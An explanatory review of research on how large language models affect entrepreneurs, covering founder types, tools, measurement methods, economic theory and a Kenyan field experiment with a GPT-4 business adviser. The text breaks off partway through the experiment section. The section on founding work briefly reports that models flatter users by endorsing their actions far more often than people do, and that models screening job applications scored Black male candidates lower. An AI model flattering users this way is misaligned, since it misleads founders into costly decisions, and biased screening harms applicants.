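# How Large Language Models Affect Entrepreneurship and Who Gains

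## What founders do, what the AI tools do, and how the effects are measured

Entrepreneurship is the work of starting and running a business at one's own risk. A founder starts a business, alone or with others, and usually has little money and many unrelated jobs to do, including some they are not good at. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and then answer questions and write text or code on request. ChatGPT is the best known. Since its release in November 2022, founders have used LLMs to write software, draft business plans, answer customers and get advice on what to do next.

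Economists and management scholars have used experiments and statistical studies to examine how large language models affect entrepreneurship, and their results differ on who gains. Cheap expert help could be most valuable to founders who lack skills, contacts or money, or it could favour those who already know which questions to ask and which answers to reject.

### Three kinds of founder

Studies probably disagree partly because they look at different people. Owners of small local firms, such as a shop, a hair salon or a car wash, already have customers, seldom have outside investors, and judge a year by revenue and profit. OpenAI reports that, of the entrepreneurs who actively use ChatGPT, 22 percent work in professional and agency services, 21 percent in retail and e-commerce, 12 percent in home and trade services, 11 percent in health and beauty, and 8 percent in food and hospitality.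 Its examples are everyday tasks, such as a contractor revising an estimate, asking about a permit rule and drafting a follow-up message, or a retailer writing product descriptions and planning a promotion. These figures come from the company that sells ChatGPT, and they leave out owners who use no AI.

Many people in professional services have no staff, so headcount, a common measure for young companies, is useless for them. Freelance designers, translators and consultants sell their own hours. They can use an LLM in their work, but it also competes with them, since a client can ask it for a translation directly. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites data from OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork in which AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours than comparable work, but no higher hourly rates. Clients also kept paying people for tasks that AI could do.

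Startups are young firms that aim to grow fast, often with venture capital (money from funds that buy stakes in such firms). They are a much smaller and richer group. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) covers 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. On average, they employ about 11 people, pay them about $120,000 a year, have raised $3.1 million and have annual sales of about $686,000. More than a third are in information technology.

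Official counts can combine these groups. A freelancer who registers a trading name and a team that plans to raise millions may each file one business application, and many applicants never hire anyone.

### The work of founding

Lu, Zhao and Zheng (2026), in *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship*, reviewed 112 articles on generative AI, which includes language models and other systems that produce text, code, images or sound. They split founding into four stages: spotting an opportunity, evaluating it, assembling resources, and launching and growing the business. In practice, founders go back and forth between these stages. Many of the articles study employees or students, so they are better evidence of AI's effect on single tasks than on businesses.

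Coming up with ideas is the easy part of starting a business, and an LLM can list fifty in a minute. Boussioux and colleagues (2024) found that outside raters preferred business ideas from people working with AI to ideas from people working without it. But other founders can get the same ideas. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), stories written with AI help were rated more creative but were also more alike.

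AI tools can help founders test demand by drafting a survey or a sales page, but they cannot supply the customers. Bilgram and Laarmann (2023) showed that people without technical training could use the tools to turn a product idea into an early digital prototype. LLMs may also make up figures for the size of a market, an error known as hallucination.

How much of the building an LLM can do depends on the product. It can write code, which is all or most of what a software firm makes. It can also write a bakery's website and emails to suppliers, but people still have to do the baking. Selling involves a lot of writing in any trade, which suits LLMs. Dillon and colleagues (2025) found that workers with an integrated AI tool spent about two hours less on email each week, a fall of roughly 17 percent.

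Founders can also use LLMs to write pitches to investors. Ramoglou and colleagues (2026) found that experts rated AI-written accounts of a venture as clearer and more persuasive. But investors may think less of founders who use AI, since Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people saw AI users as lazier and less competent than those who had other help or none. In hiring, an LLM can write the job advertisement and screen applications. A case study by Koteczki and colleagues (2025) estimated that this saved about 13 hours per recruitment. Screening can also be biased. An and colleagues (2025) found that several models gave Black male candidates lower scores than others with comparable qualifications.

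Founders also have to decide which product to build, what to charge and whether to carry on. LLMs give fluent advice on all of these decisions, but they tend to agree with users. M. Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. A founder who asks why an app will succeed is likely to be given reasons it will. Users do not reliably catch errors either. In a problem-solving study by Krupp and colleagues (2024), participants accepted more than half of the wrong AI answers as correct. How useful the advice is therefore depends a good deal on who receives it, which is a reason to expect unequal gains even where everyone has the same tool.

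### The tools, from 2022 to 2026

A study of founders in 2023 measures the effects of the models available that year, which are now very old. GitHub Copilot, which went on general sale in June 2022, suggests code as a programmer types. It helped people who could already program, because they had to judge each suggestion. ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022 and let people without technical skill ask questions in ordinary language. It ran on a model called GPT-3.5. The stronger GPT-4 arrived in March 2023, and an experiment that gave business owners an AI adviser that year could offer them little better than GPT-4.

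AI app builders such as Replit Agent, Bolt and Lovable came into wide use from late 2024. The user describes an application in words, and the system writes the code, runs it and puts it online. For founders without a technical partner, this was probably a bigger change than ChatGPT, but data that end in 2023 or early 2024 cannot show its effect.

The next tools were agents, which pursue a goal over many actions, using other software, with a person checking in now and then. Anthropic's Claude Code, released in February 2025, could read a project's files, change them, run the tests and try again. By late 2026 the strongest public models, among them Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, could work this way for long stretches. But when staff at the research organisation Epoch AI tried these two and four other models on real tasks from their own jobs in November 2026, none met their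 standard for an employee, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its publications.

Prices have fallen even faster than abilities have improved. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls by about 47 percent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66 percent a quarter, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later.

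The five benchmarks behind the estimate in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) cover mathematics, science and games of skill. None resembles running a salon, and founders also spend time checking and redoing the output. The newest model may stay expensive while last year's becomes nearly free. Even so, the price of a capable model seems unlikely to explain much of any lasting gap between founders, at least among those with a phone and an internet connection.

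### Randomised experiments and difference-in-differences

Founders who adopt AI early tend to differ from those who do not. They may be more ambitious or better funded, so they might have grown faster even without it. A randomised experiment deals with this problem by assigning the tool to founders at random.

Suppose 400 shop owners take part in a study and a lottery gives 200 of them an AI adviser. Six months later, the owners with the adviser earn an average of $315 a month and the others $300. Because the lottery spread ambition and money about evenly across the two groups, the estimated effect of the adviser is the $15 difference, or 5 percent. The effect differs by how well the shops did beforehand. Among the stronger half, owners with the adviser earn $440 and those without it $400. Among the weaker half, the figures are $190 and $200. The average combines a 10 percent gain for the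 stronger half with a 5 percent loss for the weaker half, so a study of who benefits needs both figures.

An experiment also needs enough shops, because profits vary a lot from one small business to the next. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of that spread, is $150, the $15 effect is 0.1 standard deviations. With 200 shops in each group, luck alone would often produce a gap that large. A small experiment that finds "no effect" may have been too small to detect one.

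ChatGPT reached almost every country and industry within months of its release, so researchers who study whole economies can't randomly assign access to it. They mostly use difference-in-differences instead, which compares the change over time in a more affected group with the change in a less affected one. Suppose the number of new firms per year rises from 2,000 to 2,500 (25 percent) in an industry where AI can do much of the work, and from 1,000 to 1,100 (10 percent) in an industry where it can do little. The 10 percent rise is used as an estimate of what would have happened in the first industry without AI, so the estimated effect of AI is the remaining 15 percentage points.

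This comparison assumes that the two industries would have followed the same trend without AI. If interest rates or a wave of layoffs hit them differently in the same months, researchers could mistake the result for an effect of AI. They therefore check whether the groups moved in parallel before the release. Gupta and colleagues found no sign of earlier divergence in startup employment, which supports their case but doesn't rule out a new shock that arrived at the same time as the tool. The method also measures only a relative effect, so if AI raised firm creation by 5 percent in both industries, the estimate would not include that increase.

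### The exposure index

To compare how much LLMs affect different industries, most researchers start from a score for each occupation. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks in an American database of occupations. A task counts as exposed if an LLM could at least halve the time it takes a person, with no loss of quality. In their main measure, a task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could do this, 0.5 if it would take extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which two score 1 and four score 0.5, has an exposure of (2 + 2) / 10 = 0.4.

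The exposure of a firm or industry is then the average over its occupations, weighted by how many people work in each:

$$E_i = \sum_o s_{i,o} \times E_o$$

Here $s_{i,o}$ is the share of the staff of firm or industry $i$ who work in occupation $o$, and $E_o$ is that occupation's score. An invented industry of meal-delivery kitchens serves as an example. Its scores for cooks and dishwashers are close to the 0.04 or so that *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports for short-order cooks and for dishwashers. The remaining numbers are made up.

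| Occupation | Exposure score | Share of staff | Share of payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks | 0.04 | 50% | 37.5% |
| Dishwashers | 0.04 | 20% | 12.5% |
| Online marketers | 0.60 | 20% | 37.5% |
| Bookkeepers | 0.50 | 10% | 12.5% |

Weighted by headcount, the industry's exposure is 0.020 + 0.008 + 0.120 + 0.050 = 0.198, or about 20 percent. Some studies, such as *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), weight by pay instead, which raises the kitchens' exposure to about 31 percent because the marketers earn more than the cooks. The startups studied by Gupta and colleagues average 31 percent by headcount, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but that study uses a different set of occupation scores. An effect quoted for a "fully exposed" firm is the difference between a firm with a score of 1 and one with a score of 0, which are much further apart than two typical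 startups.

Researchers use staff shares from before ChatGPT's release so that the measure doesn't include AI's effect on hiring. The scores are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. On the main measure, human raters and GPT-4 agreed about 66 percent of the time, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge some odd results, such as a fairly high ranking for barbers. The scores reflect what looked technically possible in 2023, whether or not anyone used it, and a high score can mean either that AI helps a worker or that it replaces one.

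The scores are also hard to apply to founders, because the employment data behind them mostly leave out the self-employed, and a business with no staff has no occupational mix to average. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Marchesi and Tang, 2026) instead measures how much AI can help with the tasks of starting a firm in each industry. This measure suits founders better, since an LLM may help a restaurant's founder write a business plan even if it doesn't help the cooks.

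### What customer support led people to expect

The idea that AI would narrow the gaps between founders draws heavily on a study of customer-support agents. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from American small-business owners. Their employer gave some of them an AI assistant, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant was built on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's model, and suggested replies that the agents could use, edit or ignore.

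Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. That difference overstates the assistant's effect, because the first group was already resolving 2.0 an hour before getting it. The researchers used difference-in-differences, adjusting for each agent's usual performance and time in the job, and estimated a gain of 0.30 problems an hour, or 15 percent. A small randomised pilot gave similar results.

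Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 percent. (In the first version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper, from April 2023, the gains were 14 percent on average and 34 percent for novices, and those figures are still often quoted.) The best agents gained little speed and lost a little quality. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. This is probably because the supplier gave extra weight to top performers' conversations when training the system, so novices who used it were in effect following those agents' habits.

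Other early experiments also found that weaker performers gained most from AI. Noy and Zhang (2023) studied professional writing, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) studied law students, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) studied management consultants. It was natural to expect that weaker founders would also gain most.

The findings on support agents may not apply to founders, though. The agents did one well-defined job, customers brought them the problems, and the assistant had learned from thousands of good answers to similar problems in the same company. A founder has to work out what the problem is, and there is no archive of correct answers for a particular shop. When Otis and colleagues (2026) gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, the stronger performers did better and the weaker ones did worse.

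## What economic theory predicts about entry, success and the division of gains

An AI tool can make a business cheaper to launch, speed up part of its work, or change its owner's decisions. These effects help different people, so economists' predictions about who gains depend on which effect they consider.

### The decision to start a business

Suppose a woman with a salaried job is thinking of starting a firm. It has a chance *p* of succeeding, and if it does it will be worth *V* to her. Launching it costs *F* whether or not it succeeds, and she gives up an income of *w*. If she cares only about the average result, she starts the firm when

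$$pV - F > w$$

This means *p* has to be above (*F* + *w*) / *V*. If *V* is $400,000, *F* is $60,000 and *w* is $40,000, she needs a better than 25 percent chance of success. If AI does enough of the coding and marketing to cut *F* to $20,000, the threshold falls to 15 percent.

Now take 100 potential founders whose chances of success range evenly from 0 to 50 percent.

| | Before AI | AI cuts the launch cost | Competition also lowers *V* |
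|---|---|---|---|
| Launch cost *F* | $60,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Value of success *V* | $400,000 | $400,000 | $240,000 |
| Lowest chance worth taking | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| People who start a firm | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Average success rate | 37.5% | 32.5% | 37.5% |
| Successes | 18.75 | 22.75 | 18.75 |

When only the launch cost falls, the success rate drops even though no founder's chances have got worse. The 20 newcomers have an average chance of success of 20 percent, so they add four successes and 16 failures. A lower success rate among new firms is therefore weak evidence that AI harms founders.

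Cheaper entry draws in weaker candidates, but in this example five-sixths of the gain still goes to the stronger ones, who would have started a firm anyway. Those 50 founders save $40,000 each, or $2 million in total. The newcomers gain only about $20,000 each on average, or $400,000 in total, because many of them were nearly as well off in their jobs.

Early data fit some of these predictions. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, found that more small firms and fewer large ones started in the parts of China best placed to use ChatGPT. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) reports that the quantity and quality of new ventures have diverged. Marchesi and Tang, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, found no change in the rate at which American firms closed, but their data end in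 the third quarter of 2023, when firms started after ChatGPT's release had had little time to fail.

Entry can also rise because people lose their jobs. If the woman loses hers and can't find another, *w* falls to zero, and at the old launch cost of $60,000 she again needs only a 15 percent chance. A count of new firms therefore doesn't show whether founders entered because AI lowered their launch costs or because they lost their jobs.

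AI may also improve businesses that would have existed without it. *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cao and Bhatia, 2025) treats this as a separate effect from making new ideas affordable, and the two effects can divide the gains differently. A $40,000 fall in launch costs is worth the same to everyone who was already going to launch. But if success is worth $400,000 and AI raises each founder's chance of it by a fifth, a founder whose chance rises from 40 to 48 percent gains $32,000 on average, while one whose chance rises from 20 to 24 percent gains $16,000.

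### When everyone's launch gets cheaper

The last column of the table adds competition. If *V* falls to $240,000, the lowest chance worth taking goes back to 25 percent, and the same 50 people start firms as before AI. But they are worse off than before. A founder with a 50 percent chance now comes out $60,000 ahead of her old job on average, down from $100,000. Customers get the benefit through lower prices.

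New founders alone would not push *V* down that far, because some potential founders would stay out as *V* fell. If each extra founder lowered *V* by $10,000, *V* would settle at $300,000, with 60 people starting firms. Founders whose chance of success is above 40 percent would then be worse off than before AI, and those with lower chances would be better off. The strongest founders would lose most from competition because they were the most likely to collect *V*.

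A larger fall would need some other source of pressure, such as established firms using the same tools to cut their prices, customers doing the work themselves with a chatbot, or new products becoming more alike. Lu and colleagues describe a study by Cheng and Gao (2026) of 291,314 launches on Product Hunt, a website where founders present new products. The share of distinctive launches fell from 25 to 16 percent after ChatGPT's release. This lends some support to the crowding argument, though similar products don't always compete for the same customers.

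### Cheaper experiments and the precedent of cloud computing

The model so far assumes that the founder spends all of *F* before learning anything. In practice, founders and investors spend in stages, because it is virtually impossible to know the true potential of a venture based on new technology at the start (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015, *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*). The first money pays for a test, such as a prototype or a trial with a few customers. If the test goes badly, the investors stop funding the venture. When tests get cheaper, more ideas are worth testing.

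Something similar happened in 2006, when Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet. Before then, a web startup had to buy servers without knowing whether anyone would visit its site. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) studies how this change affected startup funding and illustrates its theory with a venture that needs two rounds of money. The first round costs $4 million and tests the idea. If the venture passes, a second round of $10 million buys a 40 percent chance of a $100 million sale. Passing the test is therefore worth $40 million minus $10 million, or $30 million. Investors should pay for the first round only if the chance of passing is at least 4/30, or 13.33 percent. If the first round costs $2 million instead, a chance of 6.67 percent is enough. The lower cost therefore lets investors fund more ventures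 that are unlikely to pass the test but are worth just as much if they do.

To check this, Ewens and colleagues used data on 8,961 startups that raised their first round between 2002 and 2010. They compared industries that cloud computing helped, such as software and online retail, with industries that it hardly touched, such as drugs and semiconductors. In the industries it helped, first rounds became 15 to 27 percent smaller. The number of startups raising a first round each year rose from about 375 to more than 700 in those industries and from about 350 to 450 in the others. Investors in the industries that cloud computing helped backed younger founders, fewer of whom had started a company before. They also took fewer board seats, and more of the startups failed.

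The extra failures look more like the result of long shots than of worse ideas, because the startups that did raise a second round gained 15 to 20 percent more in value between rounds than similar startups in the other industries. Cheap tests also did not lower the cost of building a large company. Three years after their first round, startups in the two groups had raised about the same total.

This gave more inexperienced founders a first chance, but with less guidance from their investors. Ewens and colleagues suggest that accelerators, short programmes that mentor groups of young startups, grew partly to provide the missing guidance.

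Like cloud computing, AI makes the first version of a product cheap, and it may go further because an LLM can keep doing work after the launch. But it could also make some tests less useful. In the example, the first round is worth $3 million to investors when a venture has a 10 percent chance of passing the prototype stage. Suppose AI makes prototypes so easy to build that 16 percent of such ventures pass, while the chance of a sale after passing falls from 40 to 25 percent. The same number of ventures succeed, but the first round is worth only $2.4 million because investors spend more second-round money on failures. Investors may respond by waiting for paying customers, which take a founder longer to get than a prototype.

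### Bottlenecks

Building a product faster doesn't help a startup much if another part of the business limits its output. A three-person startup that installs booking software in dental clinics might have one person who can sign up 4 clinics a month, another who can adapt the software for 6, and a third who can train the staff of 3. The startup completes 3 installations a month, and it would still complete 3 if AI let the programmer adapt the software for 18 clinics. If AI instead let the trainer handle 5 clinics, output would rise only to 4, because the startup can't sign up more than 4 clinics a month.

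*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls such steps "weak links". A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

A founder who works alone is in a better position than the three specialists because she can move the hours she saves to her other tasks. Suppose each job takes her 5 hours of building, 3 of selling and 2 of training, so that she finishes 4 jobs in a 40-hour week. If AI did all the building, she could finish 8, provided she found enough customers. Further improvements in the AI's building would not take her past 8. In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation*, the worker also spends the saved time on the remaining tasks, and the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so automating one task changes how much the firm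 gains from automating the others.

The order of the steps also affects how much checking a person has to do. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work in which AI can carry out several steps in a row while a person checks only the last result. If each check takes an hour, four consecutive AI steps need one hour of checking, but they need four hours if a person has to do something after each step.

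Long chains of steps work only if the AI is reliable. If it gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it completes a four-step chain correctly only 41 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, that rises to 81 percent. Better AI can therefore make little difference to a firm for a while and then suddenly make it worth reorganising the work. Demirer and colleagues found in records of business processes that AI did neighbouring steps far more often than chance would predict. When the steps that suited AI were scattered, firms used it for fewer of them.

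This probably favours new firms a little, since they can arrange work around AI from the start, while an established company has to change people's jobs. But a founder still has to find the step that holds the business back. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) treat finding where AI creates value as a separate difficulty, the mapping problem.

### Choosing among an AI's suggestions

Advice is different from labour, because bad advice can leave a founder worse off than no advice. Suppose a good suggestion adds $20 a week to a shop's profit and a bad one takes away $10. If *q* is the share of good ones among the suggestions that the owner acts on, her average gain per suggestion is

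$$20q - 10(1 - q) = 30q - 10$$

An owner gains only if *q* is above one-third. If she acts on ten suggestions, she gains $80 a week when six are good but loses $40 a week when only two are.

The value of *q* depends on how good the AI's suggestions are and how well the owner tells the good ones from the bad. Two owners with the same tool can therefore get different results because of judgement alone. Suppose the AI makes 100 suggestions over a few months and 30 are good. An owner with good judgement acts on 80 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones, which is 24 good and 14 bad, and gains $340 a week. An owner who acts on all 100 loses $100 a week.

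If the AI improves until 60 of the 100 suggestions are good, the good judge gains $880 and the owner who acts on everything gains $800, so judgement still helps but matters much less. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly finds, using a mathematical model of how people take advice, that even people who are poor at spotting errors can do well by accepting most of an AI's recommendations, as long as it is much more accurate than they are. So if an early experiment finds that weaker owners lose from AI advice, a better AI might reverse the result. For many of a shop's decisions, though, the AI would also need information about the street, the customers and the owner's finances that it hasn't been given.

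Advice can also change how much the owner finds out for herself. In *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a rational person who takes AI advice and then decides how much more information to gather can end up making worse decisions. For example, an owner must choose between two suppliers, and the right choice is worth $1,000. Calling their other customers would make her right 85 percent of the time but would take time worth $150. Without AI, calling leaves her with $700 on average and guessing leaves her with $500, so she calls. An AI that is right 75 percent of the time gives her $750 without any calls. If she called as well, she would still end up with $700, because she would follow the calls whenever they disagreed with the AI. She therefore stops calling, and the share of her choices that are right falls from 85 to 75 percent.

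She is $50 better off on average, so this is not a mistake. It becomes one if she overestimates the AI's accuracy, or if the calls would have taught her something useful for later decisions.

### When AI narrows the gap between founders and when it widens it

Experiments on AI at work disagree about whether it helps weaker or stronger workers more. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, list ten, of which seven found that AI narrowed the gap. The three that found a wider gap covered investment analysis, debating and entrepreneurship. To explain the difference, Benzell and Myers model a job with two tasks, where a worker's output is

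$$Y = \sqrt{L_1 \times L_2}$$

Here $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the worker's skills at the two tasks. Workers hand a task to AI only when AI does it better. For a software founder, the tasks might be coding and selling. Suppose a weaker founder scores 1 at coding and 4 at selling, a stronger one scores 9 and 16, and AI can code but can't sell.

| AI's coding skill | Weaker founder's output | Stronger founder's output | Gap |
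|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 25 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 36 | 12 | 24 | 12 |

At first only the weaker founder uses the AI, because it supplies a skill she lacks, and the gap in their output narrows. Once the AI codes better than both founders, they both use it, and their output differs only because one sells better. From then on, each improvement in the AI's coding is worth more to the better seller, so the gap widens in absolute terms, though not as a ratio. The stronger founder produces six times as much as the weaker one at the start and twice as much at the end. Whether AI has made the two more equal therefore depends on whether one measures the difference between their incomes or the ratio.

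In this example the stronger founder is better at both tasks, but founders' skills are often more lopsided. Suppose a well-connected founder scores 4 at coding and 36 at selling, for an output of 12, and an engineer with few contacts scores 9 and 4, for an output of 6. An AI with a coding skill of 9 raises the first founder's output to 18 and does nothing for the engineer, so the gap doubles from 6 to 12. An AI with a selling skill of 16 would instead raise the engineer's output to 12 and close the gap. The same tool can therefore narrow the gap in one group of founders and widen it in another.

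Benzell and Myers think AI narrowed the gaps between workers in most experiments because it was better than the weakest workers but not yet better than the best, and because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Among 1,618 Americans, scores on the math and verbal parts of a university entrance test had a correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match. If they are right, results from 2023 may not hold for the coding tools of 2026, which are better than many more of their users.

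Cao and Bhatia expect AI to substitute for founders' managerial knowledge, which is broad but seldom very deep, so that people without it can start firms more easily. Deep technical knowledge should become more valuable, because experts can hand over routine coding and concentrate on product design. They also point out that software produced quickly with AI tools can become hard to maintain as a business grows, and the founder then needs someone who understands it.

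The model assumes that people know when the AI is better than they are. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since some experiments, including the one with Kenyan business owners, found people doing worse with AI. People may also differ in motivation. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) concludes that on difficult tasks, where nobody rewards people for using AI, it is likely to amplify existing skill and motivation.

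### Competitive advantage when everyone has the tool

A founder who gains from AI may not keep the gain. *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, argues that a lasting advantage must come from something valuable that rivals don't already have and can't copy. By this test, AI is valuable, but rivals can have it too or copy its use. If several startups offer a low-cost AI therapist built on similar models, their products will perform about equally well, and the lasting winner will probably be the one with the best source of patients or referrals. Early users may still have a temporary lead, according to the article.

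Barney, a professor of strategy, and Reeves, the chairman of a consultancy's research institute, add that AI is more likely to remove an advantage than to create one, but may amplify an advantage that rivals can't use AI to copy. A translator who wins clients because she writes well may lose that edge, while one whose clients trust her with confidential contracts can use AI to serve more clients. If they are right, AI favours founders who already have something scarce, such as a brand or loyal customers.

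The main reply is that people can own the same tool and still differ in how well they use it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) looks for this in chess by comparing the same players in ordinary tournaments, in tournaments where each player could use a chess program, and in tournaments where the programs played alone after people had chosen and tuned them. Once programs entered the game, being good at chess no longer predicted winning, and neither did having a particular program. But players still differed consistently in how well they worked with the programs, and this skill was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their skill at ordinary chess.

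If business works the same way, AI could change which founders do best instead of favouring those who were already ahead. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a player soon learns whether trusting the program was right, whereas an owner who changes her prices may never find out. The chess programs also predate LLMs and needed much more tuning than a chatbot does. Rivals can also learn to work well with AI if a short course can teach it.

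How long such a lead lasts may depend on how fast AI improves. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) describes three cases. If AI had stopped improving in 2024, it would eventually have become a standard tool like Excel, with little effect on who earns more. Easier entry could also have lowered profits overall. If AI keeps improving, firms that quickly adopt each new version can have a series of temporary advantages. If it surpasses the most capable people, profits go to the owners of scarce assets such as patents, brands and supply chains. The second case looks closest to 2026, and it favours founders with the time and curiosity to keep trying new tools.

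The argument about lasting advantage also matters less for a small local business than for a startup that hopes to dominate a market. A salon owner competes with the few other salons her customers can easily reach. If she uses AI to fill empty appointments and the other owners don't, she can earn more until they do.

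## A field experiment with AI advice for small-business owners in Kenya

In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave about half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). To their knowledge, nobody had tested before whether AI advice could improve an entrepreneur's results. Unlike the customer-support agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, these owners could ask anything about their business, and they had to choose which answers to act on.

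### The owners and the adviser

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a Kenyan research organisation, and recruited the owners through a Facebook advertisement for a paid survey. The advertisement didn't mention AI, so it was unlikely to attract AI enthusiasts in particular. To stay in the study, people had to run a business, pass basic attention checks and complete three surveys between late May and August.

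The median owner was 26, had run the business for a year and had a college degree. About two-thirds were men. The most common trades were food, clothing and farming, and others ran cybercafes, hair salons or car washes. Profits across the sample averaged about 19,600 shillings a month, or roughly $120, but 5% of owners made less than 2,650 shillings and 5% made more than 55,000. The owners were younger, better educated and used the internet more than Kenyan shopkeepers in general.

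After the third survey, the researchers randomly gave 322 owners the adviser and 318 owners links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. They balanced the groups by gender and earlier performance. The guides served as a placebo. People seldom read guides of this kind, and only one owner in the study mentioned them when describing later changes to the business. Because both groups received some help and regular reminders to use it, a difference between them is less likely to come from the feeling of being helped.

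The adviser ran on GPT-4, and owners reached it through WhatsApp, the messaging app that nearly 90 percent of Kenyans use. The researchers spent several months writing instructions for it to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources, use simple English and avoid costly or high-tech solutions. If an owner asked how to raise money, it would suggest approaching relatives or forming a *chama*, an informal savings group, rather than seeking venture capital. It answered most questions with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one of them.

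Owners also got about five minutes of online training. It warned them that the advice might be wrong, urged them to think carefully about which suggestions to follow, and showed them how to ask a good question. For example, a farmer should describe the farm, the crops and the drought before asking how to make more money.

Nearly nine in ten owners with access used the adviser at least once. The median user sent only eight or nine messages in two to three months, though a few heavy users raised the average to 17. For most users, any effect on profits therefore came from a handful of conversations.

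### How the researchers measured performance

In each survey, owners reported their total sales and profits over the past 7 days and the past 30 days. Profit meant what was left after all expenses, including employees' wages but not the owner's own pay. Owners whose businesses had closed entered zero.

The researchers combined the four answers into one index because any single figure from a small business is noisy. They measured how many standard deviations each answer was from the control group's average, then averaged the four results. In the control group, monthly profit after the start of the experiment averaged about 25,700 shillings, with a standard deviation of about 27,900, so an owner who made 53,600 shillings would score 1 on the profit part of the index. The researchers also capped extreme answers so that one owner's unusually profitable month could not dominate the result.

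The typical owner completed the first of four follow-up surveys on 5 September and the last on 24 October. Of the 640 owners, 634 answered at least one survey and 622 answered all four, so dropouts could have distorted the comparison only slightly.

### Who gained and who lost

The version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* published in *Management Science* reports no detectable average effect. During the follow-up, owners with the adviser made about 26,000 shillings a month and owners without it made about 25,700, a difference of less than $2.

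The researchers then split the owners at the median performance before the experiment. The adviser's effect was more than 0.20 standard deviations worse for the weaker half than the stronger half. Weaker owners with the adviser did nearly 10 percent worse than weaker owners without it, while stronger owners "may have benefited" by more than 15 percent. These figures compare owners over the same weeks. Average profits rose in both groups during the study, so an owner who did worse because of the adviser could still have earned more than before.

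A 95 percent confidence interval is the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well. A revised draft by Otis and colleagues (2024) gives the most detailed published intervals, though its estimates differ slightly from the final ones.

| | Effect in SD, top 1% capped | 95% confidence interval | Effect in SD, top 5% capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −0.13 |
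| Stronger half | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Gap between halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.23 |

(The researchers estimated the gap separately, so it doesn't exactly equal the difference between the two rows above it.)

The evidence for the loss among weaker owners is stronger than the evidence for the gain among stronger owners. The interval for the loss is narrow and excludes zero, and in the appendix to the published version its p-value is 0.02 after a correction for running several tests. The gain is larger but much less certain, because stronger owners' incomes vary more. Its interval includes zero, and its corrected p-value is 0.09.

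The stronger owners' gain also depends on how the researchers treated very high answers. When they capped the top 5 percent of answers instead of the top 1 percent, the gain fell by about half and the loss among weaker owners grew. Otis and colleagues point out that stronger owners with the adviser did better than those without it across most of the range of results, so a few outliers do not explain the whole gain. Even so, the harm to weaker owners is better supported than the benefit to stronger ones.

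The confidence interval for the average effect rules out a benefit as large as the largest average gains in earlier experiments with AI at work, about 0.40 standard deviations, but not a modest one. The best estimate in the February 2024 draft was equivalent to a gain of 3.2 to 4.4 percent in profits and revenue, about a third of the gain from training by people. The study was too small to detect an effect of that size.

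### What owners did with the advice

The weaker and stronger halves of the owners used the adviser in much the same way. Among users, weaker owners sent an average of 18.7 messages and stronger owners sent 15.5. Their questions were about equally long, and both groups asked most often about new business ideas, farming and money.

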